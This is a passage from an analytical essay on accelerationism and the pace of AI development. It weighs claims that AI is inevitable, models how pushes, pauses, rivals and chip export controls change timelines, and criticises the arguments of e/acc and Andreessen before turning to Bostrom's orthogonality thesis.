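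His reason was that complexity grows as positive feedback ties together more and more people, companies and technologies, while a government can plan only for what it can observe and classify. Berger illustrated this with homeostats, machines that the British cybernetician Ross Ashby built to search for a stable state. Four connected homeostats with 25 settings each have about 390,000 combined settings and could become stable in a couple of seconds. A hundred have about 10^140 combined settings and would probably need far longer than the age of the universe to become stable.

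That result depends on connecting every homeostat to every other. If someone divided the hundred into 25 separate groups of four, each group could settle in seconds. Governments divide problems similarly, with one agency for aircraft and another for medicines. Berger thought that rising complexity would defeat decentralised planning too, but he didn't estimate how soon. He also expected control to pass to smaller firms and individuals. So far, the opposite has happened in AI. A few companies with enormous data centres build the leading systems, and a government can easily find those companies.

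Vincent Garton went further in an essay that June, which Neon Vagabond quotes at length. Lenin had made "What is to be done?" the standard question of revolutionary politics. Garton answered "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go". He thought people should pursue whatever they find good or interesting, while accepting that the world will work around their decisions and that they mainly serve ends other than their own.

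Readers often took this as advice to do nothing. Matt Colquhoun, who writes the blog Xenogothic, rejected that reading in *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020). He described anti-praxis as action outside established institutions such as political parties. *Anti-Politics and the Outside* (2025) similarly describes it as experiments that might change what people feel and want. Colquhoun's example is sex and marriage. People's sexual lives changed a great deal over the last century, and he thinks the lesson is to follow instincts and let institutions adapt. But institutions adapted partly through ordinary praxis, as campaigners organised for decades to change the laws on divorce, contraception and homosexuality.

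Colquhoun also wrote, in a reading guide that Neon Vagabond reproduces, that asking accelerationists for a political programme is like asking for a praxis of the theory of gravity. But engineers use that theory to build bridges and land spacecraft, so people may still have a great deal to decide about a force they can't abolish.

Garton's version is consistent, because he doesn't claim that anyone's effort will speed the process up. Berger's is less consistent, because he recommended trading outside the state's control, leaving institutions and using encryption as ways to further the process. If the efforts of scattered individuals can add up to further it, he would need to explain why the efforts of people who organise to restrain it could not also add up. A reader who commented on his essay noted that even if every institution eventually dissolves, people still have to decide how to live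 in the meantime.

### Predestination and speed

Land and Lê think humanity's track is fixed but politics sets its speed, which leaves people one collective choice. Land compared the problem of fitting freedom into a fixed outcome to one in Calvinism, the branch of Protestantism in which God has decided in advance who will be saved. In his conversation with Lê, he said that to the people who act, the future is open and the plan might fail, while nothing can surprise God, who stands outside time. Land rejected the easy solution that human freedom doesn't exist. He admitted that Calvinists never reconciled the two views, and said he would start from God's plan and treat freedom as the difficult part.

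Lê added that, as far as he remembered, Calvin let people choose how they feel about their fate. Control over speed is a different kind of freedom. A passenger's feelings don't change when a train arrives, but the driver can delay it by braking or derail it by taking a bend too fast. If politics really sets the speed, it may affect whether humanity reaches the outcome as well as when.

Calvinism shows that belief in a fixed future need not make people passive. Plekhanov pointed out that the Puritans, who believed in predestination, were the most energetic party in seventeenth-century England. The sociologist Max Weber later offered an explanation. Believers thought good works could not earn salvation, but they looked to their own hard work for signs that God had chosen them. They worked to reassure themselves, not to change the outcome. An engineer might similarly join an AI company to feel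 that he is on the winning side, even if he thinks the company would do just as well without him.

Land's recent advice leaves unclear whether cooperating with the process speeds it up. "You can't command the process, but you can move with it," he told Sobchak (*In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, 2025). He said the only agency left was to cooperate with what is happening instead of resisting it. A sailor who moves with the wind gets somewhere but adds nothing to the wind, whereas an engineer who builds AI adds to the process he is moving with. If his cooperation speeds it up, his refusal would slow it down, at least until someone replaced him. If neither makes any difference, Land's advice is only about how to do well for oneself.

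### Beliefs that make themselves true

Land also told Lê that capitalism has already taken the future and is "flowing back to us". There is no evidence that future events cause earlier ones, but expectations about the future do influence the present. This is the useful part of hyperstition, Land's idea of a fiction that helps make itself real. The usual example is cyberspace, a word the novelist William Gibson popularised in the 1980s, before most people had used a computer network. Some programmers who read him tried to build what he had described. O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* connects hyperstition with art that invents fictions to call forth a new kind of person.

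Social scientists have studied the same mechanism, which Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail makes its customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", because Oedipus killed his father as a result of the steps his parents took to escape a prophecy. Forecasts can change an economy in this way, but they can't change the weather, to which the critic Mark Fisher compared economies in a lecture that Colquhoun quotes.

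Whether the claim that AI is inevitable works like the rumour depends on what people would do if they didn't believe it. Suppose two countries are deciding whether to build a powerful and dangerous AI system, and the numbers stand for how well off each ends up:

| | Country B holds back | Country B builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country A holds back | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 9 |
| Country A builds | A 9, B 4 | A 7, B 7 |

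Each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and to build if the other builds, so A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to build. If A puts the chance at 20%, its expected payoff is 8.8 from holding back and 8.6 from building, so it holds back. If A puts the chance at 30%, the figures are 8.2 and 8.4, so it builds. The same is true of B. If a speaker persuaded both governments that AI is inevitable, each might raise its estimate from 20% to 30%. Both would then build and end up worse off than if both had held back, and the speaker's prediction would seem to have been correct.

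A credible treaty could be self-fulfilling in the same way, by persuading each country that the other will hold back. But in Land's story of the Italian cities, buying the cannon was the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither city's decision depended on what it expected the other to do. People who think AI will give its first owner a decisive advantage believe governments are in the same position as those cities. People who think even the winner could lose control of AI may see the choice as closer to the one in the table here.

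Confidence that AI is coming already feeds the investment loop by helping to pay for chips and attract engineers. Investors' doubts in autumn 2026 showed that this confidence can also reverse. Nobody has measured how much of the money or talent in AI comes from the belief that it is inevitable, rather than from the hope of profit or the quality of the systems.

Belief can't supply missing knowledge either. Land's series of dates pointed to a climax in 2012, but enthusiasm could not have produced it with the computers of the time. Hyperstition also can't support the claim that AI will arrive whatever people think. If a prediction comes true only because people believe it, they could prevent the outcome if they stopped believing it.

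### What "inevitable" can mean

Land has accused people who worry about AI of contradicting themselves. As jamie247 sets out the charge in *The AI Trilemma*, they say both that advanced AI will inevitably cause human extinction and that human intervention can decide what happens. A commenter replied that there is no contradiction if "inevitable" means inevitable once people have failed to act in time. Someone in a boat drifting towards a waterfall can believe that no one survives the fall and still row for the bank.

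"Inevitable" has at least five meanings in these arguments, and only one of them makes effort pointless:

| What "inevitable" means | Example | What effort can change |
|---|---|---|
| It will happen whatever anyone does | An eclipse | Nothing |
| It will happen because enough people have reason to bring it about | An audience leaving a burning theatre | The outcome, if people's reasons change |
| It will happen sooner or later | A birth | When and how it happens |
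| It will happen unless people act in time | A boat going over a waterfall | Whether it happens |
| It will happen if people expect it to | A run on a sound bank | Whether it happens, by changing what people expect |

Unlike an eclipse, the development of AI still depends on people, who pay for the chips, run the factories and pass the laws. If AI systems came to do all the research, run the factories and control the money, human effort might no longer be one of Plekhanov's conditions, as Land expects. Until then, someone can believe that advanced AI will arrive sooner or later and still have good reason to try to influence when it arrives, what is ready beforehand and who controls it. How much one person or company achieves depends on whether others would have done the same work anyway or will undo it.

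## How much does a deliberate push or delay change?

A single push or delay can shift the arrival of every later technology, even in a process that accelerates itself, if the speed of progress depends only on what people have already achieved. If progress instead depends on something with its own schedule, such as the supply of chips, the effect shrinks over time. Rivals may also cancel part of what one company or country does, or copy it and make the effect larger.

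### Pushes that last and pushes that fade

Suppose again that A, the level of technology, starts at 1 and initially grows by 5% a year. A government pays for a burst of research that raises A at once from 1 to 1.1, then returns to its usual spending. Under hyperbolic growth, A would have taken 1.8 years to reach 1.1 without the push. After the push it follows the same path it would have followed from 1.1 anyway, so every later milestone comes 1.8 years early. Under steady exponential growth, the same push brings every later milestone forward by 1.9 years.

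Now imagine that A has no influence on its own growth. Its yearly gain still rises by 5% a year, but for an outside reason, such as a growing population. The equation is dA/dt = 0.05e^(0.05t), where t is the number of years since the start and e is about 2.718. After the push, A stays 0.1 higher than it would otherwise have been. As the yearly gains grow, A needs less time to rise by 0.1, so its lead, measured in time, shrinks.

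| Equation | Year A reaches 2 without the push | Lead from the push | Year A reaches 10 without the push | Lead from the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = 0.05A² | 10 | 1.8 years | 18 | 1.8 years |
| dA/dt = 0.05A | 13.9 | 1.9 years | 46.1 | 1.9 years |
| dA/dt = 0.05e^(0.05t) | 13.9 | 1.0 year | 46.1 | 0.2 years |

Without a push, exponential growth and growth from an outside cause produce the same curve here, so we can't tell from a record of steady growth whether a push would last.

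The philosopher Toby Ord gives a formula that explains the lasting lead. As Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, if growth depends only on the level reached, so that dA/dt = f(A), the time it takes to climb from a starting level A₀ to any later level A′ is:

$$t(A') = \int_{A_0}^{A'} \frac{1}{f(A)}\, dA$$

The integral adds up the time each small gain takes. A push from 1 to 1.1 removes the time between those two levels and leaves the rest unchanged, so the process reaches every later level earlier by the same amount. This holds for almost any f that stays above zero, so one small push can have a permanent effect even on a process that accelerates itself sharply.

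Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes advancing progress as moving civilisation's internal clock forward. If a brief burst of faster progress puts everything a year ahead, everything should stay a year ahead after the burst ends. But if only some fields advance, the others may hold them back. For example, a better method of training AI might be unusable until there are chips that can run it, and by then someone else might have found the method anyway.

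Late in a hyperbolic process, a constant lead in time can still produce a large gap in levels. In year 16, A would be 5 without the push and 9.2 with it. Someone who compared only those levels might conclude that the push had been decisive, although it had brought everything forward by less than two years.

### Lasting changes and missed years

Ord's *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* distinguishes temporary from permanent ways of speeding up progress. A reform that made research permanently 10% faster would raise the 0.05 in the equations to 0.055. Under exponential growth, the resulting lead keeps growing, from 1.3 years when A reaches 2 to 4.2 years at 10 and 8.4 years at 100. Under hyperbolic growth, the lead is 0.9 years at 2 and 1.6 years at 10, and it never exceeds 1.8 years, because all of the growth in that equation happens within 20 years, which limits how much time a reform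 can save. In this hyperbolic example, the permanent 10% reform never gains more time than the single 10% push.

Delays work the same way in reverse. If growth depends only on the level reached, stopping all research for a year makes every later milestone exactly a year late. If an outside cause sets the pace, the same stop delays level 2 by half a year and level 10 by only about five weeks.

AI falls somewhere between these cases. Better software helps produce better software, but factories supply chips on their own schedule. Economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) combines the two in a model of the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The period lasts 18 months if a company uses half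 its computing power for research.

If the company halves its research share from 50% to 25%, the period lasts 22.1 months, a delay of about four months. The delay is that short because the company keeps getting more chips. With only the chips it started with, the same formula gives a period of about 32 months at 50% and 45 months at 25%, a delay of 13 months. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't a forecast, since Gan took many of them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

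### "Someone else would build it"

People who build AI often argue that holding back would change nothing. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Anthropic has argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Barnett and colleagues tell engineers that their only real choice is between hastening full automation and waiting for others to start it.

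A rival may well build the same system eventually, but the leading company can still affect when it appears. If the nearest rival is six months behind and carries on as before, the leader delays the system by six months if it quits.

The effect of being first depends heavily on how long the world would otherwise have waited. If the push that raises A by 10% came from a discovery that a rival would have made a year later, the lasting lead under hyperbolic growth shrinks from 1.8 years to about one month. That month comes from the extra progress people made by using the discovery during that year. Under exponential growth, there is no lasting lead.

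The argument is persuasive for nearly simultaneous inventions, such as Hall and Héroult's aluminium process, but much weaker for inventions that came decades after they became possible, such as the maser. A company can't tell which kind of discovery it has made just from having competitors.

### How rivals respond

Economists need to know not only what rivals would have done anyway, but also how they react. Displacement is the share of one actor's effort, or restraint, that others' reactions cancel. If a company adds 10 units of research, these are some of the possible results:

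| Rivals' reaction | Change in total research | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | +10 | 0% |
| They cut their own research by 4 | +6 | 40% |
| They cut their own research by 10 | 0 | 100% |
| They add 5 to keep up | +15 | −50% |

The same arithmetic applies to restraint. If a company cuts 10 units and its rivals add 4, 40% of its restraint disappears.

Displacement often works through the supply of chips and staff. When chips are scarce, a company that cancels an order leaves more for its rivals, so most of the effect of its restraint may be lost. If it keeps the order and uses the chips to serve existing customers, its rivals don't get them. An engineer who leaves one AI company for another may change the overall pace very little. An engineer who leaves the field is harder to replace, at least for now. Drago argues that talent limits AI progress more than money does,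 and cites reports that Meta offered one researcher more than a billion dollars. But pay like that also attracts newcomers, so any one engineer's departure from the field would matter less over time.

Gan's model suggests that rivals might reinforce one company's restraint even if no chips or staff changed hands. Three AI companies compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. Each spends half its computing power on research, and the model sets the risk of catastrophe at 75%. When one company almost stops its research, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. If they hadn't reacted, the model's formula implies that the risk would have fallen only to about 61%.

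Once one competitor drops out, the remaining companies could also become more careful, because each is more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But with fewer competitors, a small head start can also improve a company's chances more. According to Gan, a little restraint by one company makes the others slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their value, and speed up if the prize is small.

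Even with helpful rivals, the restrained company achieves only 27% of what a rule for all three would. Such a rule would stretch the 18 months to 69 and reduce the risk to 6%. One company's restraint can therefore have a small effect even when rivals cancel none of it, because the company controls only part of the industry. But the model gives each company a fixed supply of computing power, so it leaves out the chips that a restrained company might release to others. It also assumes that the companies take the risk of catastrophe seriously when they choose how fast to go.

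### When a push makes others run faster

Altman's reasoning assumed that OpenAI would join a race that was happening anyway, but a company that joins a race can also speed it up. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google and others hurried to release competing products. Drago traces today's investment boom to that release, and notes that most people at OpenAI hadn't expected the product to succeed.

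Drago also says that experts' estimates of the time until general AI have shrunk tenfold since 2020, and concludes that choices like this one brought it decades closer. The estimates can't show that, since forecasters revised them partly because the methods worked better than expected, and they might have learned this a few years later from another company's product. Still, a release that persuades investors to spend far more can speed up AI more than the company's own research does.

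Copying has a similar effect. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower does its own research but also picks up ideas from the leader, and it picks up more the further behind it is. With the numbers Gan chose, 81% of the follower's early progress comes from the leader, so if the leader speeds up, the follower does too.

Imitation also makes a leader's restraint more effective. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer new ideas to copy as it gets closer, and needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. A government that fears losing its lead may therefore have more time than the lead suggests. But the 81% comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured how much followers learn by copying. Followers that depend less on the leader would overtake it sooner.

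Very fast imitation might even discourage the push. In Gan's model of the three companies, if each published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Real companies publish late and keep some discoveries secret, so they can still gain by moving first.

### Would progress catch up after a pause?

Critics of a pause in AI development argue that the potential for progress would build up during it. Manufacturers would keep making better chips, and researchers would have ideas they weren't allowed to try. When the pause ended, companies could use the chips and ideas all at once. People call this built-up potential an overhang. If it is large, a pause delays AI only a little and ends in a sudden jump in capability, which leaves people less time to adapt to each new level of AI.

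Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates how much a 12-month pause would delay a company's research if computing power quadruples each year. After the pause, the company could repeat its original research path, month for month, with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it still used half, it would complete 18 months of progress in about 11 months under the model's assumptions, so the pause would delay finishing that work by only about 5 months.

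More chips also make a pause harder to maintain. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it secretly resumed research at the start of a joint pause. If it resumed two years in, it would need less than 6 months because it would have many more chips, and the leader would have less time to notice and respond.

A commenter on *Against Argument from Overhang Risk* made the same point with graphics chips. If each generation is four times as good as the last and three generations appear during a three-year pause, a billion dollars buys 64 times as much computing power afterwards.

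Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for Overhang* (2023) contrasts two simple views of what happens after a pause. Either AI catches up with where it would have been, or it resumes at its old pace and stays behind by the length of the pause. The first would happen if growth followed an outside schedule, and the second if growth depended only on the level reached. Stein-Perlman expects something in between. Companies learn from each large training run how to do the next, and AI progress helps bring in money and speed up research, so a pause would interrupt learning, funding and research as well as the use of chips.

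Historical evidence gives little support to the idea that a delayed technology fully catches up to its old trend. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a trend that recovered quickly after an outside event interrupted it. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and didn't properly resume until 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines that had been developed for aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose rapidly for two years but didn't quite return to its old trend.

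AI Impacts offers several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists paused experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and strict guidelines followed the next year. Investors and students also move to other fields during a ban. And if the companies that make the banned technology are major buyers of its main input, suppliers have less reason to improve that input. Jet engines improved without demand from car racing, but AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips.

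A reader of AI Impacts objected that many technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. This reasonable objection makes the land speed record a poor guide to AI, but it holds only if chip production continues. If a ban covered only training new systems, companies could still buy chips to serve customers and later use them for training. A ban that ruined the business of selling AI would leave far fewer chips available for training later.

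Companies also couldn't expand immediately after a pause. Epoch AI's *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times* argues that investors prefer to scale up gradually and check the returns at each stage, and that larger projects take longer to prepare. If companies had to build new data centres, they would need years to use the advantage that had built up during the pause.

A limit on computing power might also make researchers look harder for efficient methods. One of Stein-Perlman's readers thought they might find techniques that worked even better at large scale. If so, progress could overtake the old trend after the limit ended. Stein-Perlman doubted this, since companies already have good reasons to look for such techniques.

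The size of an overhang therefore depends on the policy. Companies have less to release all at once when a limit rises gradually than when a ban suddenly ends. Measures that make chips more expensive or slow the spread of ideas don't necessarily create an overhang.

### What happened after governments paid for research

Wartime research in the United States provides some evidence that a deliberate push can have lasting effects. During the Second World War, the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid for work on radar, penicillin and many other projects. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) traced the inventions it funded and found that the spending helped create clusters of technology companies across the country. High-tech employment and the founding of new companies rose too, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. They think this happened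 partly because inventors and companies benefit from being near one another, so places that got ahead attracted more of both.

We would expect this if local progress depended on the level a place had already reached. But a town can gain inventors by attracting them from elsewhere, so growth in some places doesn't show that the whole country advanced as much. The government also kept funding military research throughout the Cold War, and some of the lasting effect may have come from that later funding.

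At the national level, public money could displace private money. A company might accept a grant for work it would have paid for itself, or the government might hire scientists whom companies wanted. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed the evidence in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000) and found no consistent answer. About a third of the studies suggested that public money replaced private money.

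Later evidence suggests the opposite. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied industries in several rich countries using changes in defence spending, which governments usually make for military reasons. When government research funding in an industry rose by 10%, private research funding rose by about 5%. On that evidence, displacement was negative, as it also is when rivals copy a push.

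Research doesn't always grow as much as spending on it, though. Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that public funding raised scientists' pay, because their number can't grow quickly. He estimated that ignoring this could make the policy look 30% to 50% more effective than it was. AI companies competing for a small number of researchers face a similar problem, although they could avoid it if AI systems took over the researchers' work.

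### Chip controls as a test of delay

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions are the closest thing to an experiment in delaying AI, but they slow only one country, and nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

The early controls left large gaps. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a system from the Beijing company Moonshot, approached the performance of leading American systems although Moonshot had much less computing power. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that the company had improperly extracted capabilities from American models and used restricted Nvidia chips. Companies could also rent chips abroad. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes reports that in early November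 Moonshot was seeking remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe, which American law did not then prevent.

On 19 November 2026, a new American rule began requiring licences for large amounts of this overseas computing power. Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips at an Indonesian data centre immediately after the US government announced the rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

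The effect on AI systems themselves is less certain. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. A source said the new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.

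Chips were only part of the reason for Z.AI's delay. OpenAI and Anthropic had also become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Gan's follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and American companies and officials were now restricting both, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown comes from the chip controls.

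If Moonshot's forecast is right, the controls would cause repeated delays. A company that releases a system every six months releases six in three years, twice as many as a company that releases one every year. If each release is an equal step forward, the slower company falls another six months behind every year. But it might make larger improvements between releases, or learn to do more with fewer chips. Z.AI has already tried to do more with fewer chips. In November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and said that a new design let the model match others with two to three trillion.

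The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace the Chinese companies that can no longer rent their chips. If the data centres succeed, the rule could slow AI development in China while giving American companies more computing power to speed up their own.

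## Does a tendency to accelerate make acceleration good?

A tendency to accelerate can't by itself show that people who can change the pace of technology should speed it up rather than slow it down. Some accelerationists say that if the universe tends towards more energy use and more intelligence, people should help it along, but that conclusion needs a separate reason to think the tendency is good. The case for acceleration is much stronger when it rests on what technology does for people, although evidence about those effects could also favour slowing down.

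### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that urges people to speed up technology, especially AI. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, quotes the May 2022 tweet that announced it, posted by an account named Beff Jezos. The account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had led work on quantum machine learning at Google X and later founded a computing company (Lonsdale, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*). *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (*Science*, 2025) describes e/acc as the most prominent form of the belief that AI should develop without restraint.

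Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the reasoning behind it. They start from free energy, which is energy that can do useful work, such as the chemical energy in sugar. Using it disperses it as heat and increases entropy, a measure of disorder. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures more free energy and disperses it faster.
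2. Living things do this well, and more copies of them do more of it, so life that reproduces becomes more likely.
3. Intelligence helps living things find energy, so it becomes more likely too.
4. Companies and states resemble larger organisms, and markets direct resources to the ones most useful to civilisation. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence.
5. People should help this process accelerate, and so follow the "will of the universe".

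Beff Jezos and bayeslord add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life, because they think intelligence must move into machines to spread beyond the solar system. If machines replaced people and captured more energy than people could, the five steps would give no reason to object.

They base an argument against regulation on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. By their summary, a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They infer that regulation slows civilisation's progress by making companies more alike. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means success in reproducing, which isn't always good. For example, bacteria that vary widely in drug resistance adapt quickly to an antibiotic, which is bad for the patient.

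### What the physics shows

The first step comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls the idea dissipative adaptation. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a collection of particles in surroundings at a constant temperature, while an outside force keeps doing work on them. They compare the chances of two outcomes, X and Y, from the same starting point. In simplified notation, their main result is:

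$$\ln\frac{P_X}{P_Y} = \ln\frac{\Omega_X}{\Omega_Y} + \ln\frac{R_X}{R_Y} + (\Psi_X - \Psi_Y) - (\Phi_X - \Phi_Y)$$

P is the probability of an outcome, and Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements would produce it, which favors disordered outcomes. R is the chance that the process would run backwards, which is higher when no large barrier separates the outcome from the start. Ψ is the average heat given off during the process, divided by the temperature. Φ is a correction that grows when the heat varies a lot from one run to the next.

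In their simplest example, a particle sits in the middle of three hollows, with equal barriers to its left and right. An outside force keeps raising and lowering the left-hand hollow together with its barrier. When the particle hops left, it usually does so while that barrier is low, and it gives off heat as it drops into the lowered hollow, while hops to the right give off none. If the barriers are normally ten times as high as the typical energy of the particle's random jiggling, the particle hops left about 27 times as often as right.

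The researchers chose the forces so that the particle was equally likely to hop back from either side, which removes the influence of R. The example therefore supports only the conclusion that, all else being equal, an outcome is more likely if reaching it reliably gives off more heat. Perunov and colleagues say they don't predict that matter will follow whichever path gives off the most heat on average.

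Everything else is seldom equal, and systems sometimes adapt in ways that make them absorb less energy. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh, 2022) calls England's theory "still somewhat controversial" because its link to actual physical systems is unclear. It also describes a simulated chemical system in which England and two colleagues found that the final states absorbed less work than the earlier ones. A wine glass can behave in the same way. When a singer hits the right note, the glass absorbs energy until it shatters, and the fragments no longer respond to that note. England told Nautilus in 2020 that adaptation sometimes leads to growing energy absorption and sometimes to its "extinction". He had not yet managed to apply the theory rigorously to living cells, let alone to companies and markets.

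*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed check of the physics behind e/acc, raises further problems with applying the theory to the whole universe. The theory requires an outside source of energy. The Earth has the Sun, but the universe has no known outside source. Life also makes little difference to how much energy a planet disperses. Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as the Earth and turns it into heat without any living things. A dark forest absorbs more sunlight than pale sand, but a lifeless dark surface such as asphalt does too.

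Black holes are an even bigger problem, because they contain far more entropy than all the stars. By the same post's calculation, dropping nutrients into any realistic black hole left by a dead star would produce more entropy than feeding them to bacteria for any number of generations. Someone who wanted to maximise entropy would therefore have no use for civilisation. Beff Jezos and bayeslord obviously want something else, and they write about turning free energy into "utility". But then utility is the goal, and nobody can derive from the equation what counts as utility.

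### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how one follows from the other. The first four steps of the e/acc argument describe what happens, and the fifth is a claim about what people should do. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about the nutrients, that doesn't justify letting her die.

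England doesn't treat physics as a guide to life either. In Carroll's *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*, England pointed out that if someone throws a cat off a tower, a physicist can ask how fast it is moving when it lands, while a biologist can ask whether it is still alive. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, and answering both doesn't settle whether it was cruel to throw the cat.

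Philosophers have tried to close Hume's gap in several ways. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", he ought to pay, because of what promising is. Critics reply that this works only for people who already accept the practice of promising. Even if Searle is right, his example doesn't show that we ought to accelerate technology, because a tendency to accelerate is not a promise.

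Philippa Foot looked for standards in the nature of living things. Oaks need deep roots to survive, so deep roots are good in an oak, and she thought some traits are good in human beings for similar reasons. This is a more promising way to get values from facts, but it doesn't help e/acc. The universe isn't a living thing with needs, and a standard based on human nature would count against a process that replaced human beings.

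Other philosophers think goodness might turn out to be a natural property, as water turned out to be H₂O. Chemists could identify water with H₂O because they found H₂O in rivers and rain. To identify goodness with energy use, someone would likewise have to find the two together in the clearest cases. But a burning oil field can disperse as much energy as a city, and nobody thinks the fire is as good.

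Facts can guide action more easily when someone already has a goal. If a woman wants to catch a train at noon and the walk takes 20 minutes, she should leave by 11.40. Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue this way when they say that people should seek energy beyond the solar system to preserve life and intelligence. Anyone who cares about the long-term survival of life should take the argument seriously, but it assumes that life is valuable and uses physics only to work out how to protect it. Whether building AI faster would make life more likely to survive is a separate question.

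They also care about consciousness, but say there is no need to fear "zombies", meaning intelligent machines that feel nothing, because conscious machines would outcompete them. Their only support for this is a conjecture that consciousness appears once intelligence is great enough. If the conjecture is wrong, the process they want to accelerate could fill the galaxy with machines whose existence is worth nothing to anyone, however much energy they use.

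### Andreessen's appeal to human welfare

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, borrows Land's picture of techno-capital but reverses its relation to people, writing that "it serves us." He argues that technology lets workers produce more, which lowers prices and raises wages, and that it has given people vaccines, electric light and better harvests. He expects AI to prevent deaths from many causes, including car crashes and pandemics. He lists Land and Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of his outlook, but he wants technology to support many more people, perhaps 50 billion.

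This is a better argument than the one from thermodynamics because almost everyone accepts that longer lives and less poverty are good. Economists and doctors can also check whether a technology has these effects. And Andreessen doesn't need to show that acceleration is inevitable. He ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is "open, not predetermined" and people are responsible for it.

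His evidence is weaker than his premise. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. But the ratio only measures how people share the benefits, so it can't show whether the benefits exceed the harms. Suppose an invention creates £100 million in benefits, of which its maker keeps £2 million and everyone else gets £98 million. If it also does £150 million of damage to other people's health, they lose £52 million overall, while the maker still keeps £2 million.

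Andreessen also says comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Comparative advantage means that even someone who is worse at every job can gain by specialising and trading, but it doesn't guarantee them a decent wage. If a machine can do a job for £1 an hour, a person has to accept about £1 an hour to compete for it.

Andreessen calls slowing AI down "a form of murder", because people will die whom AI could have saved. That could be true of some delays, but he leaves out the harm that delay can prevent. In 1960 and 1961 an American drug regulator, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide by asking for more evidence of its safety. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Human welfare is therefore also a reason to slow down wherever hurrying does more harm than good. Andreessen lists "existential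 risk" among the names for what he calls a campaign to demoralise people, but he doesn't estimate how large the risk is.

### Would every superintelligence want the same thing?

Land's argument is about minds rather than energy or welfare. He rejects the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defends in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligent machine could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A good planner can plan a hospital or a bank robbery, so becoming a better planner doesn't by itself change what someone wants.

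Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He also doesn't say that all the combinations are equally likely or equally easy to build.

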